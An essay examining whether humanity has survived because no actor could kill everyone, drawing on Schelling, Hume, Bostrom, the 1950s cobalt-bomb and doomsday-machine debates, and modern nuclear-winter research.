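# Has humanity been protected because no one could destroy it? The argument and what new technology does to it

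## What the claim says and why killing everyone is hard

Human extinction is the death of every human being, or of so many that the species cannot recover. Wars, massacres and epidemics have killed tens of millions of people, but none came close to causing extinction. No single actor, meaning a person, group, state or AI system that can decide and act as one, has ever been able to kill everyone. Some writers hold that this inability, called "the limit" here, has done more than restraint or wisdom to keep catastrophes bounded. If people owe their safety to the limit, they have reason to worry about any technology that weakens it.

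### Two readings

On the weak reading, humanity has survived because no one could destroy it. ZNetwork's open letter *To: The people of the world* puts this most bluntly, saying that leaders through history "labored at fostering human annihilation" and only partly succeeded because their technology was rudimentary. That overstates the motive, since most conquerors wanted land, tribute or the removal of one particular people, and had no use for a world without subjects. Quartz's *Humanity will outlive climate change and nuclear war* holds that people still cannot extinguish themselves. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, make the narrower and better supported claim that several terrorist and other violent groups have shown an interest in destroying humanity, but their ambition has vastly exceeded their capability.

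For most of history, the weak reading is true but almost uninformative. A thirteenth-century emperor could not have killed the people of the Americas, because nobody at his court knew they existed. But inability explains why something didn't happen only if somebody would otherwise have done it. The weak reading therefore explains humanity's survival only if some people wanted extinction, or would have risked it to get something else they wanted.

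The strong reading is that the limit also restrained catastrophes well short of extinction, because an aggressor who cannot kill everyone must live with the survivors. They may retaliate, refuse to cooperate, or rebuild and come back.

Retaliation is the best known of these. Deterrence prevents an act by threatening retaliation from those who would survive it. Scarry (2024), in *The Extortionist's Doctrine*, finds the structure of nuclear deterrence in an American defence official's speech, which warned that a North Korean nuclear attack on the United States or its allies "will result in the end of that regime". The threat works only if the victim's weapons survive the attack. Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, report that many political scientists attribute the Cold War's peaceful end partly to "second strike" forces, which could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate.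 Both superpowers had more secure second strike forces by the mid-1960s. Bostrom and van der Merwe also imagine the opposite case, in which a "safe first strike" could destroy an adversary before it could respond. Mutual fear could then set off a war that neither side wanted.

That thought experiment exposes a gap in the strong reading, because an attacker can strike first safely if it can disarm just one enemy. Deterrence would then fail even though billions of people were still alive and no one could kill them all. The inability to kill everyone ensures that some people survive, but they may have no weapons or no reason to fight the attacker.

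An aggressor may also spare people because it wants their cooperation, since the dead cannot work, pay or surrender. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, separates brute force, which takes what it wants, from the power to hurt, which makes someone else give it up. Extermination needs only brute force, but nearly everything else a conqueror might want requires the victim to do something, "even if only to stop or get out". Schelling's example is Genghis Khan, who early on followed a Mongol creed that the vanquished could never be friends and had to die for the victor's safety. Later he found captives more useful alive, and drove them ahead of his army so that they would be the first victims if anyone resisted. But the earlier creed treated the prospect of survivors rebuilding as a reason to kill more of them, so what survivors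 could do can give an aggressor a reason either to spare them or to kill them.

The strong reading has roots in Hume. In *Of Justice*, a section of the 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he imagines rational creatures living among people but too weak to resist them or make them feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently but justice would not, so compassion would be the only check. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians had tempted the Europeans to imagine themselves in this position, and that they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

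Hume's example supports the mechanism, because restraint did collapse where victims could not hit back. But it weakens the claim. No European crown could have killed everyone on earth at any point during the conquest of the Americas, and that limit did not protect the conquered. On Hume's account, a people's protection is its own power to resist, which it can lose while the species as a whole remains far too numerous to kill.

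### Want of motive, and luck

Two other explanations compete with the limit: the actors who had the means did not want to use them, or humanity was lucky.

The case for motive rests on a passage by Schelling about Japan, which was defenceless by August 1945. Schelling judged that the United States, even without the atomic bomb, could probably have killed everyone there through bombing, blockade, invasion and, if necessary, disease. This would have been slow and expensive, but the United States had the economic and technical capacity to do it, both in Japan and in many other populous regions. Schelling put Japan's population at 80 million, so the killing would have roughly doubled the death toll of the entire war. "We had no reason," Schelling wrote, adding that even with a reason, Americans would have lacked the persistence once their wartime fury had passed.

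The Americans could have exterminated the defeated Japanese. A defender of the strong reading might answer that they needed the Japanese alive, and Schelling supports this. In passages that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints, Schelling contrasts "unconditional surrender" with "unconditional extermination" and lists what Washington wanted from Tokyo: a government able to order its soldiers on the Pacific islands to lay down their arms, a stable occupation, and an early peace that left the Soviet Union little say. A beaten Japan could still grant or withhold all of this. But the answer only partly helps the strong reading, because Japanese cooperation would have been worth just as much to an America that could kill every person on the planet. The Americans held back because of what living Japanese could offer, and their inability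 to kill everyone had little to do with it. The example doesn't weaken the weak reading, since killing one defenceless nation after victory is much easier than killing a species that still includes large armies elsewhere.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, some are grey, and a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball, and Bostrom doesn't credit care or wisdom for that: "We have just been lucky." We were lucky in the physics, because a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, individuals could have destroyed cities, and some would have. This kind of luck is more an explanation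 of why people's power to destroy has been limited than an alternative to that limit as the reason we survived, and nothing guarantees that the limit will last.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that humanity has been able to destroy itself since the last century, and that luck rather than wisdom averted nuclear annihilation, with single individuals preventing full-scale war on several occasions. This rivals the claim that humanity survived because no one could destroy it, since it holds that the ability already existed and people survived by chance. But it assumes that a nuclear war would have caused extinction and that an ability split between two hostile governments counts as any one actor's ability, and both assumptions are doubtful. A long run of good luck is also hard to recognise, because only worlds with survivors contain anyone to study the record, a distortion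 known as a selection effect.

### Extinction, collapse and the arithmetic of survivors

Much writing on catastrophe is about outcomes less severe than extinction. Civilisational collapse is the worldwide loss of states, industry and trade, with survivors who might rebuild. Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be an unprecedented 1.2 billion deaths, but 6.8 billion people would still be alive. An argument that a technology could cause this much damage therefore doesn't show that it could cause extinction.

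Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on distinguishing catastrophe from extinction. Financial collapse, regional war and even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live in many places and circumstances, and some can adapt. An extinction argument has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Collapse could still be a step towards extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, judges a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly but expects it to cripple the world's response to whatever came next.

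A disaster could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a study of whether AI could cause extinction. He says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

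If an attack reaches a share *r* of a population *N* and kills a share *f* of those it reaches, *N*(1 − *rf*) people survive. With *N* at eight billion, *r* at 1 and *f* at 0.9999, the result is Vermeer's 800,000. For only 4,000 to survive, *rf* must rise to 0.9999995, which leaves one survivor in two million instead of one in ten thousand. If the attack kills everyone it reaches but misses one person in a thousand, eight million survive. Past a certain point, making an attack deadlier barely reduces the number of survivors, which then depends mainly on how many people the attack fails to reach.

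The formula includes the number of survivors but not where they are. One survivor in ten thousand means about a hundred people in a city of a million, and they would have to find each other, feed themselves and raise children among the ruins. A few thousand people in one valley have better prospects than the same number scattered across six continents. Still, 800,000 survivors is about two hundred times the figure of 4,000, so humanity could survive even if many groups died out.

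### Four obstacles

Anyone who tried to kill everyone would have to reach scattered people, kill those who hide or are immune, last long enough to finish, and get help from others.

Before modern transport, distance was humanity's main protection, and it still protects people a good deal. To cause extinction, ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the whole range of environments people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Bombs and bullets are poorly suited to killing on this scale because each target needs its own delivery. Living agents can copy themselves and spread from person to person, which is why Kallenborn and Ackerman regard them as the only existing weapons that terrorists could even plausibly make and release themselves on such a scale. It is uncertain whether any could reach everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh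 knows of no credible work that sets out a plausible path from a natural pandemic alone to human extinction.

Communities that saw a species-ending plague coming would isolate themselves, and an attacker would have to reach them anyway. Scientific American treats this as the key limitation on using a plague to kill everyone. The remotest settlements would have warning if the killing took long enough to reach them. People also differ in how vulnerable they are to disease. The worst epidemics on record struck the indigenous peoples of the Americas after European contact and killed 90 per cent of them, by an estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. If the same proportion of today's world population survived, 800 million people would be left.

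The attacker then has to keep killing. The dead include the people who grow the food, run the power stations and maintain the weapons, so the campaign depletes its own supplies. Vermeer's team concluded that even after society began to collapse, full extinction would require follow-up actions by an actor able to carry on without human support. Human killers also tire, age and lose interest, which is Schelling's point about persistence. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that an actor already in full control need not hurry, and that historical genocides needed only simple technology. The objection is sound if the actor has that control, but those who committed the genocides held power only over particular territories.

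People tend to underrate how hard it would be to find help. Kallenborn and Ackerman treat it as almost certain that a few of the world's eight billion people will want everyone dead. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for a wider class of actors, those who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. But a lone person can do far less than a group, and the members of a group must usually share the motive. Kallenborn and Ackerman find few ideologies that could provide that motive. The plausible candidates are creeds that would destroy a corrupt world to bring in a better one, forms of environmentalism that treat humanity as a disease of the planet, and strong negative utilitarianism, the view that morality consists in reducing suffering, which could in theory imply that all human life should be ended. No violent group has openly adopted strong negative utilitarianism.

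Even the groups that came closest made exceptions for themselves. A radical environmental group called RISE planned to kill humanity and repopulate the earth with a small band of the enlightened. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped by ÓhÉigeartaigh's account to wipe out everyone except its own several thousand members. Vermeer thinks about that many people could revive the species, so humanity might have survived even if Aum had achieved everything it wanted. Such groups also had reason to worry about blowback, the harm a weapon does to its own user or the user's side, because they needed a weapon that would kill everyone else but spare them.

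### The largest death tolls on record

The table compares rough death tolls with rough world populations to show how close past events have come to killing everyone. The share killed matters more than the count, since the world had five or six times as many people in 1940 as in 1300.

| Event | Deaths | World population | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongol conquests, 13th century | perhaps 30–40 million | about 400 million | 8–10 per cent, if the toll is right |
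| Black Death, 1346–1353 | about 40–45 million, from the share | 400–450 million | about 10 per cent |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | 1.8 billion | 1–6 per cent |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 70–85 million | 2.3 billion | 3–4 per cent |

The Mongol figure is the least certain. It relies heavily on Chinese registers that list far fewer households after the conquest than before, but a household could disappear from a register because its members had died, because they had fled, or because officials had stopped counting. The true toll may be much lower.

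Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* puts the Black Death's toll at perhaps a third of Europe's population and 10 per cent of the world's. Europe then had about 75 million people, so a third is about 25 million, or 6 per cent of humanity. The other deaths must have been in Asia and Africa, where records are thinner, and some estimates of the total are several times the figure in the table. Even for the 1918 influenza pandemic, the estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh collects range from 17.4 million to 100 million. The Second World War is the best documented of the four, and estimates of its death toll vary mostly because losses in China and the Soviet Union are uncertain and deaths from famine and disease are hard to count.

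On these central figures, no event reached Bostrom's 15 per cent, though the highest estimates for the Black Death would pass it. Except on those highest estimates, all four events left at least 80 per cent of humanity alive, and the world had more people in 1950 than in 1940. That fits the weak reading but is poor evidence for the strong one, because a death toll records what actors did and doesn't show what they could have done. Schelling's Japan shows how much the two can differ. We can learn more about what actors could have done only by examining particular cases and asking who had the motive, what they could reach, what stopped them, and whether that obstacle still holds.

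## The cobalt bomb and the doomsday machine, 1950 to 1960

During the Second World War, some of the physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that its heat might ignite the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, heating the air around them, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

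Such a reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy to the hot air faster than the air radiates it away. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, three physicists from the bomb project, wrote up a comparison of the two rates in 1946, choosing the more dangerous value wherever they were unsure of a number. They found that the air always lost energy faster than it gained it. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could produce such temperatures, and even then a further loss of energy would stop the reaction. The physicist Hans Bethe gave a simpler argument in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). A star stays hot because it is so big that radiation takes thousands of years to escape from its centre. The earth is much too small to hold its heat in this way, so a nuclear reaction in the air or the sea would quickly lose its heat and stop.

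This is the clearest case of people surviving because they could not destroy the world. No one would have needed a motive, since ignition would have been an accident. But Compton's remark suggests that he, at least, would have wanted to stop if the calculation had come out the other way.

The three physicists still warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere, with catastrophic results around the world. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (1947), Frederick Reines of the Los Alamos laboratory asked how many fission bombs of the Nagasaki type would give everyone on earth a lethal dose of radiation if their debris spread evenly through the air. He trusted his answer only to within a factor of about 20, but the number was so large that he compared the method to killing the world's people by allotting bombs to them individually.

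Nobody was close to being able to destroy humanity with fission bombs, but the hydrogen bomb, which gets its energy from fusion, was different. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, physicists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed building it in 1949. They wrote that such weapons had "no inherent limit" to their destructive power, and that they were alarmed by what the radioactivity from even a few might do to the whole globe. The historian Wellerstein (2012) reprints the passage in *In Search of a Bigger Boom*. Early in 1950, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

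### Szilard's fifty tons of neutrons

On 26 February 1950 four scientists discussed the hydrogen bomb on the University of Chicago Round Table, a weekly programme on NBC radio. The transcript was published as *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). Bethe had directed theoretical physics at Los Alamos, and Frederick Seitz and the chemist Harrison Brown had worked on the wartime project. Leo Szilard had helped to persuade the American government to take up atomic energy in 1939. The bomb did not exist, and Bethe told listeners that nobody had yet definitely conceived how to make one.

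Bethe first raised the danger of carbon 14, a radioactive form of carbon that the explosions would create in the air. He said that enough bombs might produce so much of it that life became impossible. He soon changed his mind. In his article that April, he wrote that carbon 14 decays so slowly that its radioactivity is weak, and that even many bombs were unlikely to make it dangerous. Szilard said that a state could deliberately design a hydrogen bomb to produce a more dangerous radioactive element, one that lasted about five years. It would rise into the air, travel round the earth and gradually settle everywhere as dust. Szilard had calculated that fifty tons of neutrons would be "plenty to kill everybody", and that producing them would take about five hundred tons of heavy hydrogen. Another member of the panel added in a footnote that the calculation was elementary and needed only public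 information.

Such a weapon would overcome distance, because the atmosphere would carry the dust to everyone. In the formula for survivors, *N*(1 − *rf*), the share of people reached, *r*, would be close to 1 even if the attacker made no effort to find anyone.

Szilard then raised the obvious objection: "Who would want to kill everybody on earth?" He answered that a state might want to be able to threaten it. He imagined the United States about to win a ten-year war against Russia. Russia could then announce that it would set off its hydrogen bombs and kill everyone if the Americans came any further or dropped ordinary atomic bombs on it. Szilard did not think the Americans could go on after that threat, so Russia would be invincible. The United States could make itself invincible in the same way.

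Brown asked whether any nation would kill everyone on earth to avoid defeat. Szilard did not know whether either country would, but he thought both might threaten to, and he asked who would risk ignoring them. In his scenario, a losing government risks extinction to get something else, though nobody wants extinction itself. Bethe was also thinking about threats when he said that the main, and perhaps only, reason to make a hydrogen bomb was to avoid facing a Russian ultimatum without one.

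Brown also asked whether a nation could kill everyone in an enemy country without killing its own people. Szilard replied that this would take far fewer bombs than killing everyone on Earth, but the radioactive material had to reach the right country. If the bombs were too heavy to deliver, the attacker would have to rely on the westerly winds, and nobody knew enough meteorology to say whether that would work. Brown drew the "ironical conclusion" that it was becoming easier to kill all the people in the world than just a part of them. "This is definitely so," Szilard said, and neither Bethe nor Seitz objected. Killing only a part was harder because, although it took less material, it required far more control over where the material landed.

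### The objections, and Arnold's estimate

Some other physicists reacted with "astonishment or distaste", Time reported in 1950, and the harsher critics accused the alarmists of helping to frighten the public into dangerous concessions to Russia. The skeptics pointed out that nobody knew accurately how much continued radiation it took to kill a person, and that there might be preventives or cures. They argued that a bomb's cloud would be tiny compared with a continent, and that by the time it had spread far enough to cover one it would be too dilute to do harm. They also noted that winds blow in all directions on any particular day, and that killing the whole world would take an "improbably large" amount of material. Robert Bacher, a physicist who had recently served on the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Engineering and Science, 1950) that some of the warnings described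 things that were physically possible but too improbable to deserve serious consideration for the time being.

The objection about winds is strong against a plan Brown had described, in which the wind would carry radioactivity from a line of bombs across Europe over a strip of land from Prague to the Urals. It is much weaker against Szilard's argument, because an attacker who means to kill everyone does not care which way the dust goes. Dilution does matter to Szilard's argument, but a state could offset it with more material. So the disagreement is about how much material the weapon would need and whether anyone could afford it.

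James Arnold of the University of Chicago believed that it might be possible to build a bomb that came close to killing everyone. He estimated that it would cost at least 4 to 40 billion dollars and take perhaps five or ten years. Cobalt was the only practical element for the radioactive dust, hence the name "cobalt bomb". A newspaper summarised his findings under the headline *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, but Arnold doubted that the weapon could kill the human race "to the last man". He also saw no immediate danger of anyone building it, because the burden was so great. Still, he called it an "ominous circumstance" that existing technology came so close to a practicable method of self-destruction.

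Spread over five to ten years, Arnold's figures for a cobalt bomb come to between 0.4 and 8 billion dollars a year. In the broadcast, Szilard had guessed that hydrogen bombs would push American defence spending to 40 billion dollars a year, including the cost of moving people out of the coastal cities. A cobalt bomb would therefore have taken between 1 and 20 per cent of that budget. A superpower could have paid for it, but no cult or private individual of the time could have.

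### Teller's giant bomb

The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a megaton-range weapon in 1955. A megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 0.015 megatons. Once tests had shown that hydrogen bombs worked, designers could ask how big to make them.

By one colleague's account, Edward Teller was already keeping a list of imaginary weapons on a blackboard in his Los Alamos office during the Second World War, with a method of delivery beside each. The method for the largest was "Backyard", because the weapon would probably have killed everyone on earth wherever it was set off.

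In July 1954 Teller brought a serious proposal to the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee. His laboratory at Livermore was working on two bomb designs, Gnomon at 1,000 megatons and Sundial at 10,000 (Wellerstein, 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). Sundial would have been as powerful as about 670,000 Hiroshima bombs. After Teller left the room, one committee member said he was shocked and that the device "would contaminate the earth". Rabi, who chaired the committee, dismissed the talk about it as an "advertising stunt".

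Rabi was wrong about that. Livermore kept working on Gnomon, at least, for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956. That test never took place, and Sundial was never tested either. The exact reasons are unclear because most of Teller's testimony is still secret. One former colleague told Wellerstein that Teller had been serious about the 10,000-megaton bomb "until the next enthusiasm took over". The armed forces also had little use for anything so large. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, told the same committee that once the country could routinely make easily delivered 3-megaton weapons, any new types should be smaller.

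A bomb of this size would not have killed everyone by fire or blast. Wellerstein cites a 1963 study which suggested that a 10,000-megaton explosion 45 kilometres up could start fires across an area 800 kilometres wide, which is about the size of France and roughly one three-hundredth of the world's land. Only the fallout could have threatened the species, as in Szilard's scheme, and that threat would have depended on how much radioactive material there was and how far it spread.

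The Soviet Union came closer to using a giant bomb in the way Szilard had foreseen. In July 1961, when his scientists suggested a 100-megaton weapon, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev reportedly said it should "hang over the capitalists like a sword of Damocles". Before any test, Soviet officials announced that they had such designs. But the threat was to cities, and Andrei Sakharov, who led the project, wanted less fallout. He had calculated that each megaton exploded in the air would cause some 6,600 early deaths worldwide over the next 8,000 years, or 660,000 for a 100-megaton test. He had the bomb altered to halve its power and greatly reduce its radioactivity, and the Soviet Union exploded it at 50 megatons that October. It remains the largest bomb anyone has set off.

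### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described a thought experiment in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He asked readers to assume that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its owners would protect it from attack, perhaps by putting it thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer that monitored sensors all over the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device.

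Kahn assumed the price rather than estimating it, though it falls within Arnold's range. He wanted to examine the logic of deterrence, and by that logic the machine looked ideal, because a Soviet leader who ordered an attack would automatically kill himself and his whole population, and no first strike could prevent the retaliation.

Kahn then extended the idea to smaller provocations in a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry" version. The United States would publish a list of everything the Soviet Union must not do, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. The two lists would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine.

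Kahn gave several reasons for thinking that neither superpower would build one:

- Building the machine would be the most provoking thing a country could do short of attacking, and some people found it more provoking than an attack because it might kill so many.
- Nobody could control it well enough. It might make deterrence as likely as possible to work, but if deterrence failed all the same, or someone had made an error in the computer's code, everyone would die and no human being could step in.
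- Putting people in charge of the trigger would not solve this, since neither the United States nor NATO, and possibly not even the Soviet Union, would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the entire world.
- Both superpowers were content with the status quo. The Americans already had a great deal, and the Soviets had much and expected to get more without running excessive risks.

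Kahn thought that most leaders, if forced to choose, would accept something close to surrender, or a large risk of surprise attack, before they would buy a doomsday machine. He based this on the reactions of people he had discussed the idea with. He had once hesitated to raise it in case "some colonel" wrote an official requirement for one, and was surprised to find that everybody thought the machine unacceptable. This evidence is informal, and it is a better guide to American views than to those of Soviet planners. Still, neither side is known to have built such a device. The later Soviet system called Perimeter partly automated the order to retaliate, but its purpose was to launch ordinary nuclear missiles.

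People did accept something close to the doomsday machine. Kahn described a "Homicide Pact Machine", in which each side would automatically destroy the other if deterrence failed. Its main advantage, he wrote drily, was that practical men would rather be killed by the other side's equipment than by their own. It shares many of the doomsday machine's faults in a milder form.

Kahn's argument about the status quo does not cover Szilard's losing government, which has little left to protect. But if Arnold was right that the work would take five or ten years, a government would have to start building long before it faced defeat, while it was still one of Kahn's contented powers. It would probably have a motive only when it was too late to start, unless it already had a large stock of hydrogen bombs it could adapt.

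### Does Arnold's doubt save the claim?

By 1960, a superpower might have been able to kill almost everyone, though Arnold's estimate was a calculation on paper and nobody has tested how evenly such dust would spread. No superpower tried, mostly because none wanted to. *Scientists who met madness with reason*, a Times Higher Education review of P. D. Smith's book *Doomsday Men*, concludes generously that "reason prevailed", since the cobalt bomb was apparently never developed. Kahn's explanation is less flattering, and a good part of it is that the weapon was no use to anyone who could afford it. On either account, unwillingness provided some of the protection that is credited to inability in the claim that no one could destroy humanity.

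A defender of the claim can point to Arnold's doubt that a cobalt bomb would kill the last man. If some people would have survived, even a superpower willing to build the bomb could not have destroyed humanity with it. There are physical reasons to take this doubt seriously. Reines had warned that fallout would vary considerably from place to place, and had left open how well the air of the northern and southern hemispheres mixes. The world had about 2.5 billion people in 1950. A weapon that killed 99.99 per cent of them would have left 250,000, far more than the few thousand from whom Vermeer thinks the species could recover. Many of these survivors would have died later, since they would have lived for decades on contaminated ground where the radiation halved only every five years or so, but Arnold may well have been right that some people would have lived.

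On this account the limit was real, but that doesn't show that it protected anybody. It did so only if the prospect of survivors was part of the reason nobody built the weapon, and Kahn did not raise that objection. He assumed a machine that killed everyone and rejected it as provocative and uncontrollable. Those objections would apply equally to a machine that spared one person in ten thousand. The committee that heard Teller in 1954 also did not object that Sundial would leave too many survivors.

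The strong reading, that the prospect of facing survivors restrains an aggressor, does no better. The few people left after a cobalt bomb could not have retaliated, and the aggressor's own population would have been dead too, so a government considering the weapon had reason to fear the weapon itself.

However, neither superpower could be sure that fallout would kill only its enemy, and this inability did matter. If winds had been reliable enough to poison one continent and spare the next, a government could have hoped to win a war with radioactive dust, and Kahn's point about power over the whole world would have lost most of its force. The risk of blowback therefore helped make the cobalt bomb unattractive. But this protection came from being unable to limit the killing, which is nearly the opposite of being unable to kill everyone. A more precise weapon would weaken this protection without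 bringing its owner any closer to causing extinction.

Prices in the United States have risen roughly fourteenfold since 1950, so Arnold's range would be about 55 to 550 billion dollars today. That is still far beyond any terrorist group, but the largest states could pay it over a decade, and more of them now have hydrogen bombs. The remaining protection is their unwillingness, and Szilard gave a reason not to rely on it too heavily. He told the radio audience that in 1939 Americans had agreed it was wrong to bomb cities and kill women and children. Within six years, "almost imperceptibly", they had moved on to burning Japanese cities and then to dropping atomic bombs on them.

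## The nuclear arsenals of the superpowers

Neither superpower built a doomsday machine, but together they built so many ordinary nuclear weapons that scientists began to ask whether a war would have much the same effect. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the number of warheads worldwide peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Most of the cuts since then came in the 1990s. By their updated count, nine countries had about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, and Russia and the United States owned 86 per cent of them.

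| Country | Warheads in military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

About 4,000 of these warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, and roughly 2,100 are ready for use at short notice. Most nuclear states publish little about their arsenals, so all the figures are estimates.

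### How a war could kill people far from any target

In the largest war that researchers usually model, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons (0.1 megatons) each hit cities in North America, Europe and Asia. The explosions kill about 360 million people, or 5 per cent of humanity. Most survivors are far from any target, and the war would have to change the climate to kill them too. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, describes how that might happen.

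The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites things kilometres away, and the blast wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires. In a light wind these fires can merge into a firestorm, a single column of rising hot air that draws in wind from every side. According to a rule of thumb from the mass fires of the Second World War, a firestorm needs at least 1.3 square kilometres of city with half the buildings alight at once, and about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre.

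How long the soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the layer where weather happens, rain washes most smoke out within days or weeks. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain, so particles can stay there for years. Soot can also rise further on its own, because it absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it. According to the National Academies, smoke from the Australian wildfires rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020.

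Soot in the stratosphere spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, and the cooling that follows is called a nuclear winter. The climate modeller Joshua Coupe told the magazine Eos that the sunlight reaching the ground falls by about 75 per cent within the first couple of years. Average rainfall drops by about 58 per cent, and after two or three years the temperature is nearly 10°C below normal, compared with about 5°C below today's level at the height of the last ice age. Crops fail even in countries that had no part in the war.

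The soot would also heat the stratosphere, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) describes simulations of a large war in which the world loses about 75 per cent of its ozone at the worst point. At first the soot blocks much of the extra ultraviolet light, but the soot clears before the ozone recovers.

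Richard Turco and four colleagues named nuclear winter in 1983. Their model was a single column of air over the middle of a continent, so it could not show how winds would carry the smoke or how the oceans would reduce the cooling. That same year, two Soviet scientists published a simulation that included winds. They started with 150 million tonnes of smoke, the amount researchers still use for a full-scale war. In the simulation, the smoke spread worldwide and cooled the land far below freezing. Funding for this work shrank in the late 1980s and the 1990s, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn 2026), a submission to a United Nations panel. It revived when philanthropists paid for studies with modern climate models.

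The best-known estimate of the famine is by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and nine colleagues, who in 2022 compared the effects of six amounts of soot. They used a climate model to calculate changes in temperature, rain and sunlight, and put those into a crop model that simulates maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. A third model covered sea fish. The table gives four of their six cases, starting with three wars between India and Pakistan and ending with the full-scale war.

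| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the full-scale war, the world's crops yield about 90 per cent fewer calories in the third and fourth years. To estimate deaths, Xia's team assumed that every country had eaten its food stores by the end of the first year, had stopped trading food, and gave half of its animal feed to people. They also assumed that each country gave 1,911 calories a day to as many people as it could and nothing to the rest.

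Some of these assumptions make the toll too high, such as that farmers do not switch to hardier crops and that nobody makes food in new ways. Others make it too low, because they include more efficient rationing than any real government would achieve, and the crop model leaves out ultraviolet damage and shortages of fuel and fertiliser. The figure of five billion is therefore an estimate of what would happen if the soot rose as assumed and people did little to adapt.

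### How much soot would rise

The argument over soot has centred on a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs. In 2014 Michael Mills, Alan Robock, Brian Toon and a colleague assumed that the war would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere at heights of about 9 to 13.5 kilometres. They found that the soot would cause the coldest average surface temperatures in a thousand years and shorten growing seasons by up to 40 days.

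In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory simulated the fires instead of assuming where the soot would end up. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than earlier studies assumed, but the vast majority of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

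Hess (2020) notes in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* that both groups used the same climate model. When the Los Alamos team put 5 million tonnes of soot at the height Mills had chosen, they got much the same cooling as he had. So the two groups mostly agree about what soot does once it is high enough, but disagree about how cities burn.

Robock and Toon's side objected that Los Alamos had simulated a fire in the wrong kind of city. The laboratory had used a suburb of Atlanta because it was reluctant to pick a foreign target. Robock calculated that the area a Hiroshima-sized bomb would burn there held only 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre, which was far too little for a firestorm and less than a tenth of what the Indian and Pakistani cities held. Los Alamos had also assumed dry air, although water vapour releases heat as it condenses in rising smoke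 and can push the plume several kilometres higher. The simulation covered only 40 minutes of fire, while Hiroshima burned for hours.

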